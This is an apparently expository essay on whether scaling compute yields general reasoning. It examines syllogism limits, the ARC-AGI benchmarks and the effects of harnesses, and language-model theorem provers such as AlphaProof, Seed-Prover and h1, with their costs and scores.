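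Many researchers shared these doubts. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Most respondents worked in universities, which cannot afford the largest training runs, and that may have made them less enthusiastic about scale. They also had less to lose by expressing doubts about it. Because the question was whether current approaches would be sufficient, a respondent could agree with Ho and colleagues that compute had produced most of the progress so far and still answer "very unlikely".

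### A claimed limit on logic

A proof that learning from data cannot produce reliable reasoning would be a stronger objection than any of these. Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, claim to have found such a limit. They study syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". There are 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. By their definition, a system reasons at the symbolic level if it recognises every valid form and can construct a counterexample to every invalid one, including in situations unlike its training data.

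They give two reasons why a trained network must fall short.

1. The training data cannot separate all the valid forms. From the premises above, both "all A are C" and "some A are C" follow, under Aristotle's assumption that there are some As. A language model that fills in the missing first word has to divide a total probability of 100 per cent between "all" and "some", so it cannot be certain of both.
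2. The network learns two conflicting jobs at once. To recognise an object it should fill in parts that it cannot see, but to reason correctly it must add nothing to the premises.

The first argument confuses the probability of choosing a word with the probability that a statement is true. A person who completes the sentence also has to choose between "all" and "some", and can still know that both are correct. We can ask a model about each conclusion separately, as Dong and colleagues do in their own experiment. The second argument identifies a real source of errors, but conflicting demands during training do not prove that no network can satisfy both.

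They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 all 256 forms in four versions, which used ordinary words, pairs of words, single letters or long random strings. GPT-5 made the right decision in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, but in 15 to 25 of the 256 cases in each version it gave a wrong explanation for a right decision. It got both right in 90 to 93 per cent of cases. In Dong and colleagues' earlier tests, the best scores on this stricter measure were 46.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 82.4 per cent for GPT-4o.

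Dong and colleagues argue that the remaining errors are permanent, because training stops once accuracy reaches 100 per cent. Training on the loss continues past that point, since a model that is right with 90 per cent confidence can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Developers can also reward correct explanations. The experiment did not vary GPT-5's data or compute, so it cannot show what effect more of either would have. The trend across three generations of models is upward.

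The other three experiments used Euler Net, a small network that receives each premise as a picture of two circles. One circle inside another means that every member of the first class belongs to the second. Euler Net scored 99.8 per cent on its standard test, but only 56 per cent when Dong and colleagues drew the circles at random. They then let it generate new training examples from its own mistakes, and after 19 rounds its accuracy reached 97.8 per cent. On a new set of syllogisms derived from a dictionary of word meanings, it got 8 of the 24 valid forms completely right and 76 per cent of the answers overall. In the final experiment, they trained it to reject pictures with a circle missing, and it then sometimes treated half a circle as a whole one.

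These results show that high test scores can mislead. A network that scores 99.8 per cent may fail almost half the time when the pictures change slightly, and fixing one kind of failure may expose another. But Euler Net is a small, specialised program, so its failures are weak evidence about models trained on a large share of the world's text.

Current results in mathematics are also hard to reconcile with a general limit on language models' logical reasoning. Genewein and colleagues list a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI model produced in 2026, many with formal proofs in Lean. Such proofs are far longer than a syllogism. A model can make mistakes and still produce them, because the checker rejects any proof with a false step and the model can try again. Dong and colleagues may be right that no trained network will ever reason without error, but people also make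 errors, and mathematicians deal with this by checking proofs.

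## The ARC puzzles as a test of general reasoning

A high score in chess or on an exam may reflect knowledge that people built into a program, or examples it trained on. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that he hoped would rule out both explanations and test whether a program can work out something new. People have since tried hand-written search programs, larger language models and huge amounts of inference compute on puzzles of this kind.

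### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He does not count skill itself as intelligence, because developers can increase it as much as they like by building in their own knowledge or adding training data. For example, a program could store situations from a video game, each with a good move, and play by looking up the closest match. With enough stored situations, it would play that game well but be useless at any other.

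In Chollet's formula, each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the information a system has about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is higher when the practice examples reveal less about the test. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task that is equally difficult for both. One starts with 10 per cent of the information in the solution and picks up another 30 per cent, while the other starts with 20 per cent and needs another 60. The first is twice as intelligent on this task because it used half as much information in total.

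Training compute mostly improves skill by letting a system learn from more data, which the formula counts as experience. The formula has no term for compute itself, so a program that found the right rule from three examples by testing 10^18 candidates could still score well. Chollet mentions computational efficiency only as a possible addition.

ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded to run contests on the puzzles, also takes inference compute into account. It considers brute-force search a demonstration of skill but not of intelligence, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost. The 2019 formula gives less credit for a score that relied on more training data, but it doesn't do the same for inference compute.

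### What a puzzle looks like

An ARC puzzle usually shows three or four pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle in which every grid has three rows of three cells, with one grey cell in each row. The grey cell's position determines the colour of its whole row in the answer. If left means red, middle means yellow and right means green, a grid with grey cells at the right, right and left becomes two green rows above a red one.

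With ten colours, there are 10^9 possible answers to this puzzle. For the largest grids (30 × 30), Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, put the number at 10^900. Guessing answers is therefore hopeless, but searching for the rule might work. A program that started from the hypothesis that colour is linked to position would have only 1,000 ways to assign ten colours to three positions, and the examples would soon eliminate all but one.

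Chollet's original set had 1,000 puzzles, and he kept 200 of them private. Each has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles does not help. The puzzles contain no words and assume only knowledge he considered nearly innate in humans, such as that of objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

### From hand-written operations to sampled programs

The first ARC contest, in 2020, attracted 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee explain how the winning program, by Johan Sokrates Wind, worked:

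1. It applied 142 hand-written operations to the input grids, then applied more operations to the results.
2. It stored the pieces that this produced.
3. It combined pieces to match the example outputs as closely as possible.

The operations can form 2.9 million chains of three and about 8 trillion chains of six. The program contained no machine learning, and *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) reports that Wind developed the operations after solving 200 puzzles by hand. Lighthill's 1973 verdict that the intelligence in such programs was human fits this one well. The 2022 paper also describes a rival program that treats groups of cells as objects and uses the examples to rule out operations. The rival examined about a thousandth as many states as Wind's program before finding a solution, but solved slightly fewer puzzles.

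For years, language models did far worse than Wind's program. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 per cent in 2024. At the fourfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues report, the largest training runs grew about 250-fold over those four years. Such a small gain from so much growth is the clearest evidence in the ARC record against the claim that compute suffices without new methods.

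In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt greatly improved GPT-4o's score by using it to guide a search. He had it write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, then ran them on the examples to see which gave the right outputs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives his score as 43 per cent. On its own, GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent on private puzzles and 9 per cent on public ones. The model acted as a learned heuristic for the search, while testing programs on the examples took little computation but was an imperfect check.

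Greenblatt found that his score rose with the logarithm of the number of programs. ARC Prize estimated that beating ARC this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. If beating it means scoring 85 per cent, the threshold for the foundation's grand prize, each doubling adds a little under three percentage points. People seem to consider only a handful of possible rules, so ARC Prize did not regard success after thousands of guesses as a sign of intelligence.

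A different method, test-time training, won that year's contest with 53.5 per cent on the private set. It adjusts a network's parameters using the examples in a puzzle before the network answers. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) traces the approach to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who were using it in 2023.

### What o3 bought with compute

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize ran the test at two levels of compute, which OpenAI chose.

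| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts sampled per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Using about 172 times as much compute roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 failed. On average, each doubling of compute added about 1.6 percentage points to its score. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

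The dollar figures are less reliable than the ratio, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 and ARC Prize later revised its estimates using the prices of other models. Willison recorded the original estimate of $6,677 for a low-compute run on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 per puzzle. ARC Prize now gives $167 per puzzle for the same run.

Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's analysis of o3, argued that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, using a neural network to judge which were promising. Greenblatt's experiment is a partial exception, since extra inference compute raised the score of a model in the GPT-4 family from about 5 per cent to 43. But it also needed a search method and a way to check the programs, and ARC Prize estimated that passing 85 per cent would have taken tens of thousands of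 times more programs.

OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it is unclear how much of the result came from better general reasoning and how much from practice on ARC.

Other programs soon did as well at lower cost. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* reports 79.6 per cent on the original puzzles at $8.42 per puzzle. His system improved candidate rules over successive rounds and wrote them in plain English instead of Python. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. A score is therefore weak evidence of how much compute the puzzles require.

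### ARC-AGI-2 and very small models

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, and renamed the original ARC-AGI-1. The new rules involve several steps, and some require the solver to work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. A typical puzzle takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Longer rules also make brute force harder, because with Wind's 142 operations, going from three steps to six multiplies the number of chains by 2.9 million.

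Language models at first solved almost none of the new puzzles. Data Phoenix reported 0 per cent for GPT-4.5 and an estimated 4 per cent for o3 on low compute. Berman's program reached 29.4 per cent later in 2025, and the best models passed 90 per cent in 2026.

Some of the progress came from very small models. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with a score of 24 per cent, using a model with 4 billion parameters, about a fortieth of GPT-3's size. The team trained it on artificially generated puzzles and used test-time training. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, built a "tiny recursive model" that repeatedly revises a draft answer and has only 7 million parameters. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

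These models show that a good design can replace an enormous amount of compute on ARC. They also cast doubt on ARC as a test of general intelligence, because a network with 7 million parameters that can only solve grid puzzles outscored GPT-4.5, which can discuss almost any subject.

### Practising for the test

Chollet wanted puzzles that nobody could generate in large numbers, so that developers could not get high scores simply by training on more data. That protection has weakened. Beger and colleagues use two collections of programs that generate new examples of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could go further by asking a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then training it on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles could cover most of the ideas in the private set.

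The foundation believes that something like this happened with leading models, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses that colour code, but the prompt did not mention ARC or colours. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had learned from ARC material, but it does not show how much the model's score depended on that material, since examples of the puzzles have been public since 2019.

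Beger and colleagues looked for another sign of shallow learning. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to use each rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- create a new pair that follows it
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

On the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, the models gave the right answer 63 to 89 per cent of the time but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1 to 8 per cent.

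The low figures partly reflect strict scoring, which requires a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time, and one with a 60 per cent chance would do so about 8 per cent of the time. Beger and colleagues also ran most of the models on low reasoning settings. More tellingly, the models often contradicted a rule they had stated correctly as a program in a separate test, which someone who understood the rule would rarely do.

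### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores for Astra

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small video games. A player sees a 64 × 64 grid and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but no instructions or stated goal. The foundation tried to make every game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. It also played the games at random for up to a million moves to check that a player could not complete any level after the introductory one by luck.

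The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. Trying moves blindly therefore lowers the score, but thinking between moves does not. This closely follows Chollet's 2019 formula, which penalises experience but does not count compute. Every leading model scored below 1 per cent in March.

Scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from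 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output as before.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's next model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. The table shows some scores on private games, with the cost of each full run.

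| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from runs that differed in both effort setting and harness. When both harnesses ran at maximum effort, the Provider Adapter scored 36 points higher and cost a third less. The model was the same and the run was cheaper, so neither more training compute nor more spending on inference can explain the gain.

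News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, still a very large increase.

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models, and thinks a future general intelligence should succeed with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking one move earlier. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when the systems won.

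### General reasoning or preparation?

Astra's result is the best evidence from ARC that general models have learned to reason about unfamiliar problems. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. In 2020 Wind had to solve 200 puzzles himself before he could write suitable operations, whereas Astra wrote its own tools for games it had to figure out as it played.

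However, ARC Prize did not report whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, and developers can use the public games for practice. It also did not separate the effect of a larger training run from that of better training methods. Astra's score is therefore weak evidence that scale alone produced the improvement. A general ability would also have to carry over to other kinds of problems, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says that Astra's success does not make it a general intelligence.

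*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The small models' results make this objection convincing for the first two versions, and targeted training may explain much of the larger models' success on them too. The objection is less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, where players must discover their own goals. Running Astra on the 50 new puzzles from Beger and colleagues would be a useful test, since their five uses of each rule require more than the usual answer.

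Chollet suggested another criterion in 2024. He wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The subjects ARC Prize is considering for its next benchmark include open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Few people would find either easy, which suggests that the foundation is having trouble finding simple puzzles that the best models still can't solve.

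## Language models that write machine-checked proofs

The examples in an ARC puzzle check a proposed rule imperfectly, whereas Lean rejects every invalid proof. The provers that settled the Robbins problem and the colouring of the Pythagorean triples also had reliable checks, but they did not learn from the proofs they found. Newer provers use language models that have learned which steps tend to work.

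### How AlphaProof learns

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A Lean proof consists largely of tactics, commands that each carry out one step, such as starting an induction or rewriting part of an equation. After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or lists the goals that still need proofs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this process as a kind of game in which the position is the current goal and the facts proved so far, the moves are tactics, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.

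Training has four steps:

1. A language model translates problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, which would take people far too long. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it translated about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, and AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal problems.
2. A second network proposes tactics for a practice problem, and a search tries them. This network began as a language model trained on mathematics, Lean and other code.
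3. Lean runs each tactic. The proof is complete when no goals remain.
4. The verified proofs become training data, which makes the network more likely to propose similar tactics in future.

The translations do not have to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem is still useful practice if it has a proof.

When a problem is so hard that every attempt scores 0, the network learns nothing from it. AlphaProof then generates variants of the problem and repeats the training on only the problem and its variants. Proving the easier variants can improve the network until it can prove the original. Like test-time training on ARC puzzles, this uses inference compute to improve the heuristic for one problem rather than just to search for longer.

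In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. No AI system had reached silver-medal standard before. The result took several days of computation, according to the AlphaProof paper, as quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

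### What learned guidance does to the explosion

Suppose a proof takes k tactics and a network proposes the right one with probability p at each step. An attempt then succeeds with probability p^k, so the program needs about 1/p^k attempts on average. The effective branching factor is 1/p, and training lowers it by raising p.

| Chance of the right step | Effective branching factor | Attempts for 20 steps | Attempts for 60 steps | Attempts for 100 steps |
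|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10^20 | 10^60 | 10^100 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 million | 10^18 | 10^30 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 8 | 556 | 38,000 |

A network that chooses the right step nine times in ten can easily find a 60-step proof, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the proof's length. A 1,000-step proof would take more than 10^45 attempts. Lean cannot prevent this, because it checks whether a step is valid, not whether it helps complete the proof.

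Dividing the proof into lemmas helps much more. Suppose the network picks the right step half the time and a 100-step proof splits into five lemmas of 20 steps each. Lean can verify each lemma separately and the program can keep it, so the attempts for each lemma add up instead of multiplying. The program needs about 5 million attempts rather than 10^30. The number of attempts now grows exponentially with the length of the longest lemma, not the length of the whole proof.

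A person or a program has to find lemmas that are true, have short proofs and are sufficient to prove the theorem. Cook did this for the pigeonhole principle when he defined his new variables. Designers of provers disagree about whether the software should include a procedure for finding lemmas or leave the task to the language model.

Barkeshli and colleagues expect the combinatorial explosion to persist however much guidance improves. They think people will always have unexplored directions in mathematics, because AI systems also have limited computing power.

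### Seed-Prover 1.5 and the logarithm of compute

AlphaProof runs Lean after every tactic, while some other provers write a whole proof and check it once. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate approach from the Chinese company ByteDance. The system submits one lemma at a time to Lean and keeps each verified lemma for later use. It can also search Mathlib, Lean's main library, and run Python programs.

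The developers trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50 to nearly 90 per cent. The average attempt fell from about 15 tool calls to 10 and from 28,000 tokens to 17,000. Training compute therefore reduced the inference compute each attempt needed, as Jones had found in Hex.

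The full system adds two models. One writes a proof in ordinary language, and the other turns it into a Lean outline of unproved lemmas. The prover then works on each lemma. The system makes a further outline for any lemma the prover fails to prove, and revises the outline if it finds that a lemma is false.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The collection had 660 problems at the time and later grew to 672.

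| System | Compute per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | about 500 TPU-days | 56% |
| Seed-Prover 1.0 | 18 H20-days | 50% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 H20-days | 88% |

A TPU-day and an H20-day each mean one chip running for a day, but the chips differ, so AlphaProof's figure is not directly comparable with the others. Both versions of Seed-Prover ran on Nvidia's H20. The newer one solved far more problems with a little over half the inference compute, so more inference compute cannot explain the improvement.

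Chen and colleagues found that, with the method fixed, the number of solved problems rose with the logarithm of the compute, as Greenblatt's score on ARC had. Each equal gain therefore required multiplying the compute by the same factor. If doubling the compute adds ten problems, for example, adding a hundred takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original compute. The system found most of its solutions within a few hours, but a few came much later, as late as the 53rd hour.

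We would expect such a curve from an exponential search, where each doubling of compute adds the same amount of depth. If the problems are spread evenly over depth, each doubling then reaches the same number of new problems. Other explanations could fit the curve, but it provides no evidence that learning has removed the exponential growth.

Chen and colleagues' system solved 15 of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but they thought these were relatively simple or that it had proved trivial or simplified versions of them. They wrote that their systems were still some distance from helping with important open problems.

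### The h1 loop

People decided how Seed-Prover's models would divide the work. Sutton's bitter lesson predicts that such designs will eventually lose to simpler methods that make better use of compute. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues tested this prediction in *h1* (October 2026), a study carried out mainly at Meta.

Their program, h1, is a harness for general-purpose language models. It gives the model a Lean file with a statement but no proof, then repeats these steps:

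1. The model reasons and edits the file. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors and the goals that remain. The model can also search Mathlib and test fragments of a proof.
2. The model submits the file when it thinks the proof is finished or when it runs out of turns. A separate program checks that the proof has no gaps or extra axioms and that the model has not changed the statement.
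3. If the check fails, a further call to a language model summarises the progress, the failed approaches and any useful lemmas. The next round starts from the current file and this summary.

The loop stops when the checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out. The model can make a plan, divide the proof into lemmas or set an order of search, but the software does not require any of these. One successful run took 1,123 rounds, another took 95 hours, and the longest proof had 7,124 lines.

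With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in a single run, at an average cost of $9.17 per problem. With the later GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad for about $8 each.

### The same model at a similar cost

Developers often present a new prover together with a stronger language model or a larger budget, which makes it hard to tell whether the design helped. The number of attempts is not a fair measure of compute, because one attempt can be a single model call or a search lasting days. Moalla and colleagues therefore compared systems that used the same model, and measured compute in dollars at published prices because companies rarely disclose enough to calculate FLOP.

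Goedel-Architect first writes a blueprint, a network of lemmas that together imply the theorem. Separate agents try to prove the lemmas, and the system can revise the blueprint up to 16 times. AlphaProof Nexus, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of partial proofs and improves them. Language models rate them, and several provers, including AlphaProof, try to fill the gaps.

| Problems and model | h1 | Specialised system |
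|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 solved at $1.08 per problem | Goedel-Architect, best of four runs: 597 at $1.47 |
| Five Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% of attempts succeeded, at $121 per success | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% at $317 |
| The same five and Erdős 125, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% of attempts succeeded | AlphaProof Nexus: 72% |

Goedel-Architect's four runs also started from proofs in ordinary language, which h1 did not have. An appendix lists a second DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, for those runs, so the two systems may not have used exactly the same models, which would probably have helped Goedel-Architect. On a smaller budget, both systems solved 75.6 per cent of the problems, Goedel-Architect in a single run at $0.44 per problem and h1 at $0.46.

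The headline figures make the comparison with AlphaProof Nexus look more one-sided than it is. The five-problem result excludes Erdős 125, where Lean timeouts ended all sixteen h1 attempts and AlphaProof Nexus succeeded half the time. When Moalla and colleagues include that problem, AlphaProof Nexus is slightly ahead on single attempts. It still cost much more on the other five, even though its published cost excludes running AlphaProof.

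The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus is a simple loop like h1. On the five problems, three attempts by the basic version succeeded 75 per cent of the time at $191 per success, so a single longer attempt by h1 did better for less money. A long attempt can use what the model has already learned about the problem, which is lost when a new attempt begins. These costs leave out searches that found no proof. Including them raises h1's figure from $121 to $138, but the developers of AlphaProof Nexus did not publish an equivalent figure.

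Together, these results support Sutton's prediction about hand-designed workflows. General models reproduced most of the specialised systems' results, often at lower cost, without anyone telling them how to organise a proof.

### What the next proof costs

FC100-solved is a set of 100 research problems that mathematicians have already solved, though not necessarily in Lean. AlphaProof solved 50 of them. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 50 with an estimated limit of less than $0.30 per problem and 64 at $4.89. The extra 14 problems therefore needed at least 16 times as much money, or about four doublings, which works out to about 3.5 problems per doubling.

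If the trend continued, solving 78 problems would cost about $80 each, solving 92 about $1,300 and solving all 100 more than $6,000. If hardware improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, it alone would take about seven years to offset each 16-fold increase in cost. The real trend may be better, because Moalla and colleagues accidentally switched off the summaries between rounds. On PutnamBench, the summaries raised the same model's score from 554 to 598.

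Changing the model helped more than some large increases in budget. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 solved 66 of the research problems at a limit of $25 per problem, and raising the limit to $150 let it solve only seven more. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 66 at a limit below $9 and eventually solved 78.

Moalla and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.5 on PutnamBench also show how quickly the cost of solving another problem rises as fewer problems remain unsolved. The last column gives the extra spending per extra problem solved, including spending on failed attempts.

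| Problems solved (of 672) | Average cost over all problems | Cost of each additional solution |
|---|---|---|
| 588 | $5.28 | $6 |
| 642 | $6.63 | $17 |
| 670 | $9.17 | $61 |
| 672 | $17.86 | about $2,900 |

Moalla and colleagues ran eight further attempts on each of the last two problems. Seven succeeded on the first problem and one on the second. PutnamBench's maintainers had corrected the formal statement of the first problem since the original run, so the earlier failure may not have been due to the model.

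Moalla and colleagues interpret the gains from newer models as an example of the bitter lesson, because more training compute improved the performance of an unchanged loop. The results show that improvements in general models carry over to theorem proving. But they cannot separate the effect of compute from the effects of better training methods and data, because OpenAI and Google do not publish how they trained these models.

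### Eight open targets

Formal Conjectures is a collection of research conjectures written in Lean. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets that the collection listed as open, and it settled eight, or about 3 per cent, using GPT-5.6 Sol. For two of the eight, they first had to correct the formal statement.

One result concerns arithmetic progressions, which are equally spaced numbers such as 2, 5, 8. If we colour the whole numbers from 1 to 8 red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue, no three numbers of the same colour form a progression. With the numbers from 1 to 9, every colouring in two colours contains a progression of three numbers of the same colour. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest n for which every two-colouring of the numbers from 1 to n contains a progression of k numbers of the same colour, so W(3) is 9. The model proved that W(k) grows faster than 2^k, meaning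 that W(k)/2^k eventually exceeds any fixed number.

As with Goldbach's conjecture, no program could prove this by testing one value at a time. The other results include three conjectures about number sequences, two about networks, one about sums of whole numbers, and the existence of a highly entangled quantum state of nine particles.

The model also disproved several statements that did not mean what their writers had intended. One was the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of spaces. The Lean version lacked a necessary condition, which made it false. The model found a short, valid disproof of that version, which does not affect the real conjecture.

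Eight successes in 236 is still far beyond what Chen and colleagues reported ten months earlier. But most of the problems were variants or specialised questions, and at this success rate h1 is a long way from settling open questions in general.

### How much the harness still matters

The same study contains evidence against a simple reading of the bitter lesson. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, another loop that imposes no plan, on 100 PutnamBench problems. Both used Gemini 3 Flash and had a budget of $20 per problem. AxProverBase solved 18 problems, and h1 solved 69, including all 18 that AxProverBase solved.

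The difference came from how the two programs connect the model to Lean. AxProverBase has the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 lets it change a few lines. Generating text costs far more than rereading text the provider has stored, and h1 reread about 79 per cent of its input from storage, compared with 0.04 per cent for AxProverBase. With AxProverBase, 42 per cent of failed compilations stopped because the model tried to load a library file incorrectly. This error cannot occur in h1 because all of Mathlib is already loaded.

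On one problem from the 1972 competition, AxProverBase spent its $20 on 287 compilations. Of these, 175 failed for this reason and 84 because of syntax errors. The model solved the problem in h1 for 15 cents, after 20 small edits.

Other details of the harness also had large effects:

- Without the tools for searching Mathlib, inspecting definitions and testing fragments, h1 solved 49 of the 100 problems instead of 69. Almost any one of these tools recovered most of the difference.
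- On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. Among other things, the detailed version tells the model not to give up because a problem is famous or open.
- Humanfia, another simple loop, solved the same number of PutnamBench problems as h1 with GPT-5.5 but cost almost five times as much.

None of these features contains a strategy for proving theorems, so they are compatible with Sutton's advice not to build in human knowledge of the problem. They fit Brooks's reply just as well, since people designed the interface and worked out which failures to prevent. Moalla and colleagues accept that their tools are hand-designed and suggest that models may one day build their own. For now, a developer can get several times more or less from the same spending on inference, depending on a few choices about software.

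*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that simple loops are always best. Its program keeps track of alternative ways to divide a theorem into lemmas. A language model estimates how much work each unproved lemma will take, and the program works on the division with the lowest expected total. This resembles the heuristic search that Korf analysed, except that LEVER's estimates are learned and may be too high, so it isn't guaranteed to find the proof that takes the least work.

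With DeepSeek V4 Flash and a limit of $3 per problem, LEVER solved 77 of 80 PutnamBench problems, while an agent that worked in one long conversation solved 64. LEVER also cost 34 per cent less. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter conversations, in which the model does not have to reread all its earlier work. They did not compare LEVER with h1, which also shortens its conversations by summarising them. They also chose the problems by how much the rival agent had spent on them in an earlier run, which may have affected the comparison. Still, the result shows that a structured search can beat a simple agent that uses the same model.

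### Two exceptions and the training data

Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with specialised systems on 707 problems and found only two that a specialised system solved and h1, with the same model, did not. On one of them, Erdős 125, repeated timeouts suggest a weakness in h1's connection to Lean rather than in the model's mathematics.

The other exception, a theorem about groups called BurnsidePrimeDegree, is stronger evidence against the claim that compute can replace design. MerLean, a system that repeatedly splits theorems into smaller parts, proved it in just over three hours with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Eleven attempts with the same model in h1, which doesn't split theorems for the model, failed even though together they ran for 255 hours, about 80 times as long, and cost $6,000. GPT-5.6 Sol later proved the theorem in h1, so the need for a designed workflow may have been temporary.

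The models may also have been trained on Putnam problems and their solutions, which have been public for years, and nobody outside the companies can check whether they were. Using the same model in both systems does not remove this uncertainty. A model that has memorised a solution can reproduce it without help planning the proof, so a simple loop will look as good as a specialised workflow even if the workflow would help on unfamiliar problems.

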